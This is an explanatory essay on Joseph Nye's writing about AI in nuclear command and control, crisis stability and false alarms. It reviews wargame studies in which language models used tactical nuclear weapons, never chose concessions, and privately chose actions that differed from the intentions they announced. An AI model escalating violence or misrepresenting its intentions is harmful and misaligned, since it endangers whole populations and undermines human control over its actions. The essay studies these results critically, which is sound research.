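# Joseph Nye on AI in nuclear command and control and crisis stability

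## What did Joseph Nye say about AI and nuclear weapons?

Joseph Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard and served in two Democratic administrations. He is best known for the term "soft power", a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction instead of force or payment. He also worked on the dangers of nuclear weapons for nearly half a century, and in his last years he wrote a little about how artificial intelligence might affect those dangers. His plainest statement is in *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), a review of *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, that he wrote for the commentary service Project Syndicate. "And, of course," Nye wrote, "automaticity should not be allowed anywhere near nuclear-weapons systems." He did not define automaticity, but he had just been discussing weapons that "can make lethal decisions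 without human operators", so the word seems to mean machines acting without a human decision at the time.

The sentence carried weight because Nye had long experience of nuclear policy. From 1977 to 1979 he ran the Carter administration's policy on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In an oral history, the Rhodes Trust's *Joseph Nye*, he recalled that foreign officials would ask him why they should not have the bomb when the United States did. He returned to Harvard partly to work out an answer, which led to a seminar and then a book, *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). In the same decade he worked on Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War Project and co-edited its report, *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*. He also travelled to the Soviet Union about eight times, and eventually sat in on meetings where American and Soviet veterans of the Cuban missile crisis reviewed what each side had got wrong. In 1984, as he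 said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The American Century* (2024), he founded the Aspen Strategy Group with Brent Scowcroft and William Perry; its members, from both parties, meet each summer to discuss one security problem. Under President Clinton he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which prepares intelligence estimates for the president, and then became an assistant secretary of defense. His expertise was in deterrence and diplomacy rather than engineering, and he commented on AI as an outsider to the technology.

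### From sensor to launch order

Whether the 2021 sentence rules out a use of computers depends on where in the nuclear command system the computer is used. Specialists call this system NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. In simplified form, an alarm passes through it as follows.

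| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missiles in flight | Telling real launches from other signals |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Combining data from many sensors, identifying the threat |
| Decision | Leaders confer and choose a response, or none | Drawing up options, forecasting the enemy's next move; at the extreme, choosing |
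| Order | A coded message goes out to the forces | Keeping damaged networks working; at the extreme, sending the order unprompted |
| Execution | Crews check the order and fire | Taking over tasks from the crew |

Detection and assessment together make up early warning. A government has a policy of launch on warning if it is prepared to fire its own missiles based on sensor reports, before any warhead has landed. Bruce Blair (2014), a former US missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, calls the policy "accident-prone" and says the Soviet Union copied it from the United States. The policy is attractive because missiles that wait in their silos may not survive, but it means a false alarm can start a war.

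A state can wait before launching its nuclear weapons if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This capability usually depends on missile submarines, because they are hard to find and destroy. When both sides have such forces and trust them, neither gains by striking first in a crisis or needs to fear that the other is about to. Strategists call this crisis stability. It weakens when the retaliatory force looks vulnerable or when there is less time to check an alarm.

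With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself within set limits while a person supervises and may step in. If the person does nothing, perhaps from confusion or lack of time, the machine takes no action in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

The idea of automating the launch decision is old. Blair describes how Soviet leaders, who would not trust generals with advance authority to launch, built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. Today's proposals are mostly more modest. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient in areas such as predictive maintenance and operational planning, and includes human control of nuclear decisions among its principles. On a July 2026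 Lawfare podcast, a speaker who had interviewed several former heads of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, said that all of them wanted to keep a human in the loop. The speaker thought this was beside the point because AI is already moving into threat identification and decision support.

### What he wrote, from 2011 to 2025

Nye first approached the problem through cyber conflict. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), he asked what governments could learn from the early decades of the nuclear age. A nuclear attack would leave about 30 minutes for warning and a possible launch in reply, he wrote, while a computer that detects hostile malware might have 300 milliseconds to disarm it. "What happens to the human factor in the decision loop?" he asked. He concluded that officials would have to delegate authority for cyber defence under rules drawn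 up in advance, because there would be no time to convene a White House meeting. So he accepted automated action in cyber defence ten years before he ruled it out for nuclear weapons. He made no argument in the article about AI in nuclear command.

Nye's 2021 review discusses AI and nuclear weapons together, but only briefly. Most of it concerns chess programs, false news, drug discovery and competition with China. In a short passage on warfare, Nye warned that even with a human in or on the loop, the pressure to strike early would be strong and crises would be harder to manage. He doubted that anyone could verify a ban on autonomous weapons, but said that efforts to "moderate the drive toward automaticity" would still matter. His sentence on nuclear weapons comes next. He hoped to moderate automaticity in conventional weapons but wanted none in nuclear ones. He gave no reasons for the difference,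 and his "of course" suggests he thought none were needed.

In April 2023, Nye revisited his 1986 book in an article, *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. He listed the internet, artificial intelligence and cyberattacks together as "creating new problems for command and control", and added that more complex systems bring a greater prospect of accidents (Nye, 2023). He repeated the point almost word for word in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School. His most direct link between AI and NC3 is one clause in this article.

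Other parts of the 2023 article are relevant but don't mention AI. Nye listed launch on warning among the policies of nuclear "hawks", which may strengthen deterrence but also provoke the other side. "Enhance crisis stability" is third on his list of ten principles for avoiding nuclear war. He also judged that the oceans were still opaque enough to hide missile submarines, so second-strike forces remained secure. Near the end he mentioned AI again, "applied to autonomous weapons systems, such as submarine drones", in a list of new technical risks that governments must anticipate and reduce. He did not explain why he chose that example, but one plausible reason is that drones able to track submarines would threaten the second-strike forces he had called secure.

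Nye describes a benefit of AI for warning in only one of these texts, the July 2024 column. He was reporting on that summer's Aspen Strategy Group meeting on AI, and newspapers ran the column under various headlines, including Arab News' *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. Among AI's benefits he listed the ability to "strengthen early-warning systems", along with sorting intelligence data, improving logistics and checking computer code for weaknesses. Among the risks he listed accidental errors in programming algorithms. The remark on early warning is brief and does not include the word "nuclear". Given the author and the audience, missile warning is the natural reading, though he may also have had warning of other kinds of attack in mind.

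In the same column, Nye noted that in some settings, "such as defending against incoming missiles, there is no time for human intervention", and concluded that there a human should be on the loop and not in it. He was discussing autonomous weapons and the defences that shoot missiles down; his other example was Ukrainian devices that choose when to fire because Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. He did not extend this conclusion to launching nuclear missiles in reply in this passage, though readers could easily misapply it that way. His use of "on the loop" is also a little unusual. He stressed that people must write tight limits into the code beforehand, which requires less than having someone watch the machine, ready to stop it.

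Four months later, in Lima, President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) takes their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. The agreement came close to what Nye had asked for in 2021. He lived for nearly six months after it but is not known to have commented on it. According to China-US Focus's list *Commentaries by Joseph S. Nye*, his columns from those months opened with Donald Trump's unpredictability, the BRICS group of states, a conspiracy theory about the Los Angeles fires, and the spread of nuclear weapons.

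Nye didn't discuss AI in nuclear command in his public conversations around his memoir *A Life in the American Century* (2024) either. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he mentioned generative AI as a source of fake pictures on the eve of an election. He told the Rhodes Trust that AI was one of the great changes younger people would have to deal with. In an April 2024 interview about nuclear risk, reprinted by Exclusive.kz, he said that the threat of proliferation came less from any new technology than from doubts about America's promise to protect its allies.

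Nye also discussed command and control in his last column, which the Taipei Times ran in May 2025, the month he died. Some theorists hold that acquiring nuclear weapons would make regional rivals more cautious, as it did the superpowers. Nye replied that this presupposes "stable command-and-control systems", no serious civil wars, and the discipline not to strike first while a rival's new arsenal is still vulnerable. He thought those conditions do not hold in many parts of the world. The column does not mention AI, but it shows that he still believed safe deterrence depends on reliable command and control.

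### Detecting and deciding

The 2021 sentence and the 2024 remark are consistent if Nye wanted to keep automatic decisions, rather than all AI, out of nuclear command. They seem to conflict because he counted better early-warning systems among AI's benefits, and those systems are closely tied to nuclear weapons. But software that helps an officer tell a missile from a flare of sunlight informs a human decision, whereas a dead hand replaces it. His texts therefore imply that he welcomed AI that helps people detect an attack but would forbid AI that decides how to respond.

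Nye never drew that line himself, though others were doing so at the time. Six months before his column, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, but that its improper use in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects". They added that designers must consider the strengths and weaknesses of both people and machines. Nye left no comparable account of how an AI-enabled warning system should work.

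The gap matters most for the steps in the middle of the sequence. Suppose a president has ten minutes left to decide, and a program ranks the options and predicts what the enemy will do next. A person still gives the order, so this is not automaticity in Nye's sense, but the program's output has shaped much of the decision. Nye did not say in his published work whether he would have allowed this. Launch on warning makes it even harder to separate informing a decision from making it. If a government plans to fire as soon as it believes a warning from its sensors, a system that only detects attacks may come close to determining whether it launches.

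## Why did he think automation would make a nuclear crisis more dangerous?

Nye never explained in one place why he wanted to keep automaticity away from nuclear weapons. His reasons are scattered across four decades of writing, mostly about nuclear risk in general and partly about cyber conflict. Together, they amount to roughly the following argument. Leaders in a nuclear crisis need time to think, and machines that act on their own take it away. Such machines also make an opponent harder to predict, which tempts each side to strike first. They add complexity, and complex systems have accidents. They also have little benefit, because nuclear weapons deter even when their use is quite unlikely. Nye made most of these points himself, but he did not combine them or relate the point about deterrence to computers.

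### Minutes and milliseconds

In 2011, Nye contrasted 30 minutes of nuclear warning with 300 milliseconds for a cyber defence. Half an hour is just enough for a president to speak to advisers and question what the sensors report. Nobody can do that in 300 milliseconds, and Nye accepted that rules written beforehand would take over. The comparison shows when he thought people no longer have time to decide, but the shorter figure concerns malware, so it is no evidence that AI will shorten the warning of a missile attack.

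Nye saw a temptation to automate in both nuclear and cyber conflict. He listed "creating automated responses when time is short" among their similarities, along with the cascading effects that follow when a technology is new and poorly understood. Fast automated responses could also affect a nuclear crisis indirectly. If a program guarding a missile-warning network detects an intrusion, it might immediately disable the computers the intrusion came from. If those computers belong to the other side's military command, its leaders may conclude that someone is blinding them before an attack. This scenario is an inference from two of Nye's points. In 2011 he asked when active cyber defence becomes retaliation or offence, and in 2023 he named cyberattacks as a new problem for nuclear command.

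His wish for more time dates from the Cold War. At a 2011 seminar, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Nuclear Threats, Then and Now*, he recalled that the most important goal for him and his colleagues in the mid-1980s had been to get the nuclear powers to back away from their hair-trigger ability to launch thousands of weapons within minutes. In their project, they spoke of lengthening "the nuclear fuse". Launch on warning leaves little time for a decision, with or without a computer involved, and automating the response would remove the time that is left.

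### The pressure to strike first

Nye gave his fullest account of how machines might escalate a conflict in two short paragraphs of the 2021 review. He wrote that when two sides deploy learning systems against each other, people may find it hard to anticipate how the systems will interact. This makes speed more valuable and conflicts more intense and less predictable. He also wrote that networked societies will have too many points of attack for human operators to defend manually. He expected strong incentives for "preemption and premature escalation", and crises that would be harder to manage.

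Some of this argument comes from the book Nye was reviewing. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher as saying that governments must "overcome, or at least moderate, the drive toward automaticity", so Nye's phrase about moderating that drive is theirs. Much of the worry about unpredictability is also theirs. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, they warn that even the state using an AI weapon may not know exactly what the weapon will do. Nye wrote the sentences on pre-emption and crisis management in his own voice, without quotation marks, so he at least endorsed them. The book also calls for human beings to bear final responsibility in a crisis for the use of advanced weapons, though Nye's sentence on nuclear weapons is blunter.

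He did not say why the incentive to strike first would grow. One plausible reason is that automation would make it harder for leaders to judge each other's intentions. In October 1962 Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back from the American blockade of Cuba, and Washington could take this as a decision by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. If software had chosen the ships' course, Washington would have learned less from the same movement about what Khrushchev wanted. When two governments can't judge each other's intentions, and each knows that the other's machines can act within moments, both may fear losing their sensors and command links before their leaders have met. Either might then attack without wanting a war, to avoid being attacked first.

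This passage of the review is mainly about drones, networks and other conventional forces, so it applies to nuclear weapons only if a conventional war turns nuclear. Nye had long taken that possibility seriously. In *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, a review of the 1985 Harvard book, Mann (1987) notes the book's concern that nuclear war would most likely grow out of an escalating conventional one. On that view, automating conventional forces could make nuclear war more likely even if every government kept its nuclear forces under manual control.

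### Losing control

The 1985 book gave Nye a general theory of how a nuclear war might begin. He and his co-editors, Graham Allison and Albert Carnesale, divided opinion into schools named after birds. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trio Addresses Weapons Strategy*, hawks believe that war starts because a country is too weak, and doves that it results from provocation. Owls, including Nye and his co-editors, expect it to come from the people in charge losing control. In *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War* (Allison, Carnesale and Nye, 1986), they observed that even if the superpowers halved their arsenals, each would keep thousands of warheads and could still destroy the other. Nye told a Harvard audience in 1985 that what mattered was "use and the factors affecting use" (Kramnick, *How to Avoid a Nuclear War*). On the owls' view, a change to the command system can therefore raise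 the danger of war even if arsenals don't grow.

Owls also distrust authority delegated in advance. In his 2023 essay, Nye counted both launch on warning and the delegation of nuclear authority to battlefield commanders among the hawks' provocative policies. His best example of the danger was Cuba. In *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, Nye (2012) recounted that Soviet forces on the island had orders to repel an American invasion and permission to use tactical nuclear weapons to do it. The Americans didn't know this, and some of President Kennedy's advisers were urging an air strike and an invasion. If Kennedy had agreed, a local commander could have started a nuclear war on instructions issued before the fighting began.

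Letting a program launch when certain conditions are met also gives authority in advance, though Nye did not make the comparison. It may be worse than giving that authority to an officer, who can still hesitate. But officers can also exceed their orders. In 2011 Nye retold the story of General Curtis LeMay, the head of America's nuclear bomber force, who told a civilian official in 1957 that he would strike first if he saw the Russians massing their planes. When the official objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own. A defender of automation could fairly say that software has no policy of its own, but it will carry out its designers' policy even when events have made that policy absurd.

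Control can also be lost through accidents, and Nye did mention AI in this context, in his 2023 remarks on command and control. He claimed that complexity makes accidents more likely but gave no example or mechanism. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* offers firmer support. It expresses doubt that the Pentagon will remove needless complexity from its most crucial nuclear systems, and attributes losses in today's systems as much to poor management as to technical flaws. Technology can also improve control, and Nye credited Permissive Action Links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, with doing so. Unlike automatic launch, these locks add a condition that people must meet before a weapon can go off, rather than removing one.

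Four of the ten principles in the 2023 essay address these dangers: enhance crisis stability, reduce the impact of inevitable accidents, prevent and manage crises, and limit misperceptions through better communication. The word "inevitable" shows that he assumed things would go wrong, and he wanted to stop a fault from becoming a war. According to Kramnick, the measures that Nye and his colleagues proposed in 1985 included locks that only presidential authorisation could undo, training for top officials in the details of nuclear weapons systems, and regular meetings between American and Soviet leaders. These measures all depend on an informed person having a chance to stop and check, which a machine that launches by itself removes.

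In his chapter of the 1985 book, Paul Bracken of Yale argued that better controls had reduced the chance of a purely accidental war, caused by faulty equipment or an unauthorised launch, to almost nothing. But by Mann's account, he thought the danger of a panicked first strike during a crisis had been rising since the mid-1970s. In August 1985, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that accidental war had become so unlikely, citing reports of outdated computers and dead telephone lines in the American command system. Thirty-six years before Nye's own sentence on automaticity, the reviewer ended with a warning against automated command systems, which might be defective or "by their very perfection, could foreclose the workings of human judgment".

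### How likely must retaliation be?

One advantage of automatic retaliation is that an enemy could not hope to escape it by killing the other side's leaders or betting that they would lose their nerve. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* grants that this might be stabilising, since a state would be less likely to contemplate a nuclear strike if it knew the reply would come with machine speed and precision. But delegating retaliation to machines is also dangerous, because weapons could go off by accident.

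Nye called the general form of this dilemma the usability paradox. Nuclear weapons deter only if they could be used, but making them too easy to use makes catastrophe more likely. He explained their restraining effect with the image of a crystal ball. If the leaders of August 1914 could have foreseen 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed, they might not have gone to war. Nuclear weapons let leaders foresee comparable destruction. But Nye wrote that the greater the prospect of the weapons being used, the greater the danger that someone will drop the crystal ball.

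The case for automation depends on how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack, and Nye thought it need not be very likely. In 1962 the United States had 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet he believed the risk that even one or two Soviet missiles would hit an American city was enough to deter a first strike. If he was right, making retaliation nearly certain adds little to deterrence, while the risk of an accident remains. Nye drew this lesson about the size of arsenals and elaborate war plans, so applying it to automation is an inference, though a natural one.

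The evidence for this view is thinner than he sometimes made it sound. He relied heavily on the Cuban missile crisis, and he acknowledged other explanations for how it ended: the United States cared more about nearby Cuba, had stronger conventional forces there, and quietly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Nye also warned that caution can go too far. He described the owl's "frozen safety catch", a deterrent with so many safeguards that it might not work. An enemy who could kill the president and cut all communications might be tempted to try. The owls wanted to address this danger by protecting the people who decide, which did not require automatic launch. Their 1985 agenda called for preventing "decapitation" strikes on Washington and, as The Harvard Crimson reported, for communications that could survive a nuclear attack.

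### Coin flips and loaded dice

Even a small yearly risk may add up to near certainty over a long enough time. Nye took on this argument in a 2022 column, Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*. Its usual form compares each year to the flip of a coin. Ten flips give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one head, and in the same way a fixed yearly risk *p* gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of at least one war in *n* years. At 1 percent a year, that comes to about 33 percent over 40 years. (Nye's own illustration was slightly off. He wrote that a 1 percent risk per 40 years becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years, but the formula gives about 87 percent.)

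He thought the coin was the wrong model because it has no memory. Human dealings are "more like loaded dice", he wrote, since one throw changes the odds of the next. War was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962, and the leaders had learned from the fright. To show what a falling risk could do, he cited a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. Suppose the risk is 1 percent this year and governments cut it each year to 80 percent of what it was the year before. The yearly risks then add up to 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.0064 and so on, which comes to 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 5 percent for all time. (The exact figure is about 4.9 percent, because simple addition counts some futures twice.)

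| Assumed yearly risk of nuclear war | After 10 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 percent | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| Garwin's example: 1 percent, falling by a fifth each year | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Garwin's example plus a fixed 0.1 percent that never falls | 5% | 9% | 14% |

Garwin's example requires a rapid decline in the yearly risk, from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent within ten years and about 0.01 percent within twenty. Nye offered no evidence that the risk was falling that fast. The 1 percent starting point is not extreme, since Hellman estimates the current risk of deterrence failing at about that much a year. Whether governments keep learning determines whether the lifetime risk is 5 percent or close to certainty. The last row uses an invented figure to show how much a small risk matters if no one learns from it. This added risk has little effect over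 ten years, but it nearly triples the total over a century and makes war all but certain given enough time.

Automated systems might create such a risk. Nye conceded that purely accidental war could follow the coin-flip model, but he called such wars rare and thought that any accident might stay limited. He didn't ask whether automation would make them less rare. Software that misreads an unusual pattern of sensor data as an attack will do so every time until someone changes the program. It doesn't become more cautious after a scare, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. If rival states used identical systems, or similar ones trained on similar data, both could have the same flaw. One odd event might then set off two false alarms, and each side's reaction would seem to confirm the other's false alarm. Such an accident would be less likely to stay limited.

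Engineers can correct a mistake in every copy of a machine at once, which no one can do with generals, but they need to see the mistake first. Officers who reject a false alarm from software that only advises them can report the error so that engineers can fix it. The first serious error by software that can launch weapons itself may start a war. Designers also have no past cases to train it on, so a learning system would have no more experience of nuclear war than generals or analysts do. Nye recalled that the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have," during an argument over war plans in the early 1960s.

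### The exception for incoming missiles

In a 2024 column in Arab News, Nye accepted a human on the loop for defence against incoming missiles, which poses a problem for his argument. If lack of time justifies automation there, an advocate of automatic retaliation could say it also justifies automating the response to a large nuclear attack. A president facing one may have only minutes to decide, or perhaps no time at all if the warning came late or communications failed.

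One reply is that mistaken nuclear retaliation would do far more damage than a mistaken interception. An interceptor fired at a false target may waste an expensive weapon or, at worst, bring down an aircraft, which would be terrible and, in a crisis, dangerous. A nuclear missile fired in reply to a false alarm could kill millions and bring on the attack it was meant to answer. It is also easier to write limits into code for an interceptor, which has to hit an object on a certain path at a certain speed, while deciding on nuclear retaliation means judging whether an attack is real, who launched it and what a reply would achieve.

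The need for speed differs too. An interceptor has to act before the missile lands, but retaliation can wait if the forces that would carry it out can survive an attack. Nye believed that missile submarines gave the nuclear powers that had them this security, so a president could doubt an alarm, let the half-hour pass and still respond. That makes the nuclear prohibition consistent with his exception, although he never defended it in this way.

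The reply is weaker for a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack. Horowitz (2026) judges that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed, "and vice versa". A government with a few missiles in known places may have to use them quickly or lose them, so Nye's argument from time gives it a reason to automate. It could not safely follow his advice until its missiles were harder to find or destroy.

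## Does the evidence support his fears about automated warning and decision?

Nye based his distrust of automation near nuclear weapons on judgements drawn from history, and he ran no experiments to test them. Others have since gathered relevant evidence, mostly without mentioning him, from Cold War false alarms, simulated crises in which language models play the leaders, and surveys about automated threats. Nobody has published data on how an AI system performs inside a real nuclear command.

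### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the headquarters in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack under way. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. If the attack had been real, missiles fired from Soviet territory would have landed in about half an hour, and any fired from submarines sooner. Officers took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. They checked with the satellite and radar stations that fed the computers, and the stations had detected nothing.

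Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from an American base, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a malfunction, though he later said he was far from sure. Five missiles seemed far too few to begin a nuclear war, he did not trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that if Petrov had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation, though they might also have waited for the radars to confirm it.

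Both episodes fit Nye's view that people need time to question a machine, but the people involved also needed something to check it against. The officers of 1979 had a second source of data, and Petrov had a sense of how a real war would begin. An automatic system that fired on either alarm alone would have started a nuclear war.

But the two cases can't show that people judge alarms better than machines do. Human error probably let the exercise data into the live system in 1979, and people have also overruled good data. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. Neither nuclear alarm came at the height of a crisis like the one over Cuba in October 1962, when officers would have been readier to believe it. And the warning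 computers of 1979 and 1983 followed fixed rules, so their faults are weak evidence of how often a modern learning system would err.

### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can simulate a nuclear crisis and let language models make the decisions. No state is known to have given such a model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that no one proposes it. The simulations matter because similar models may advise the people who have that authority.

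Payne had three models play rival leaders against each other. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game and varied the language of the instructions.

| Study | Models | Task | Nuclear use |
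|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns in all, between two nuclear powers | Tactical weapons in 95% of games; all-out nuclear attack three times |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | 76 escalation scenarios, each prompt asked five times | Under 2% of answers; nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model |
| Touchent | Nine models from six companies | One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 0% to 100%, depending on model, scenario and language |

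In Payne's games, each model first assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear-level move.

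The simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move was told that this was unintended. Two of the three all-out attacks happened this way. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". This is close to the danger of unpredictable interactions between machines that Nye wrote about, although the experimenter built these accidents into the simulation.

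In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time when there was no deadline and every time when there was one. The deadline was a fixed last turn, after which a loss was permanent. The model had as much opportunity to deliberate as before, but it no longer gained by waiting. The result therefore bears on Nye's worry about pre-emption, since a leader who expects to lose everything soon has a reason to gamble. It is little evidence for his worry about time pressure, which concerns people who have too few minutes to think. Payne also cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story.

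The gap between 95 percent and 2 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the rules. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and one of the two leaders had a profile that stressed bravado and a high tolerance for risk. The multiple-choice questions used by Jensen and colleagues offered no such reward for escalating.

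Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

Small changes in wording also affected how often one model launched. In Touchent's easiest scenario, where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 percent. Five other models launched in most or all runs whatever the language. Because Touchent made launching the winning move, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians, the rates do not predict how models would act in a real crisis. But the changes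 in Sonnet's launch rate support Nye's point that such systems are hard to anticipate.

None of the three studies had human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Schneider, Juan-Pablo Rivera and others had found escalation in all five models tested and nuclear use in rare cases. The cause remains unclear. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and in the subtitle of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they answer "We Don't Know". In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that such games are useful for exposing failures in models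 that might influence decisions, but should not guide policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

### Why a government might automate anyway

Nye thinks deterrence needs only a modest chance of retaliation, which suggests that automatic launch adds little. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different use for automatic launch, which is to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

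In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some participants read that President Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

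The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read about the ordinary one. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, dropped the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. A third went to 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read both versions. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports an effect of just over 13 points on the public's belief in the threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to favour backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it more believable. The researchers suggest that they may have felt less certain of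 their estimates, or disliked facing an opponent nobody could bargain with.

These effects are modest, and survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. The scenario also removed the hardest problem for a real government, which is convincing an enemy that the system exists and is switched on. A government could be bluffing, and it would not let an enemy inspect the code to check. Still, the experiments identify an incentive that Nye did not discuss. His argument about deterrence concerned attacks on a nuclear power's own territory. A state trying to keep conquered land starts with a weaker threat and may gain more by automating it.

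### The case for better warning

The strongest argument for AI in nuclear command concerns detection. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Scharre and Depp made a similar case in 2024 and again in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). If software sorts the sensor data in seconds instead of minutes, the president has more of the missile's half-hour flight left in which to think.

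Simple arithmetic shows how much a better detector could help. If the system never misses an attack, and on any day the chance of a real attack is *a* and the chance of a false alarm is *f*, then the probability that an alarm is real is about *a*/(*a* + *f*). The figures below are invented.

| | Calm: attack chance of 1 in a million a day | Crisis: attack chance of 1 in 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
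| One false alarm per 10,000 days | 1% of alarms are real | 91% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 days | 9% | 99% |

In calm times, ten out of eleven alarms from even the better system are false, so an officer like Petrov should doubt them. In a crisis, the officer has good reason to believe an alarm, though one in eleven from the older system is still false. Cutting that to one in a hundred would be a large gain, but only if the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, when forces are moving, signals may be jammed and the data may be unlike anything the software was trained on. Schwartz and Horowitz add that better data processing helps less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort.

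Horowitz's view that governments confident in their second-strike forces are less tempted to automate in risky ways has some historical support. The Soviet Union built its dead hand because it feared an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats. China's arsenal, which they expect to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, could likewise make Beijing less inclined to automate, even as it worries its rivals in other ways. But nobody has tested this argument about incentives on governments that have access to AI.

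### A person who only approves

Keeping a human in the loop does not help much if the person has no independent grounds for refusing. One reason this can happen is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next officer in Petrov's position may trust the machine. More reliable software could make this bias worse, because people who rarely see a system fail get little practice in doubting it.

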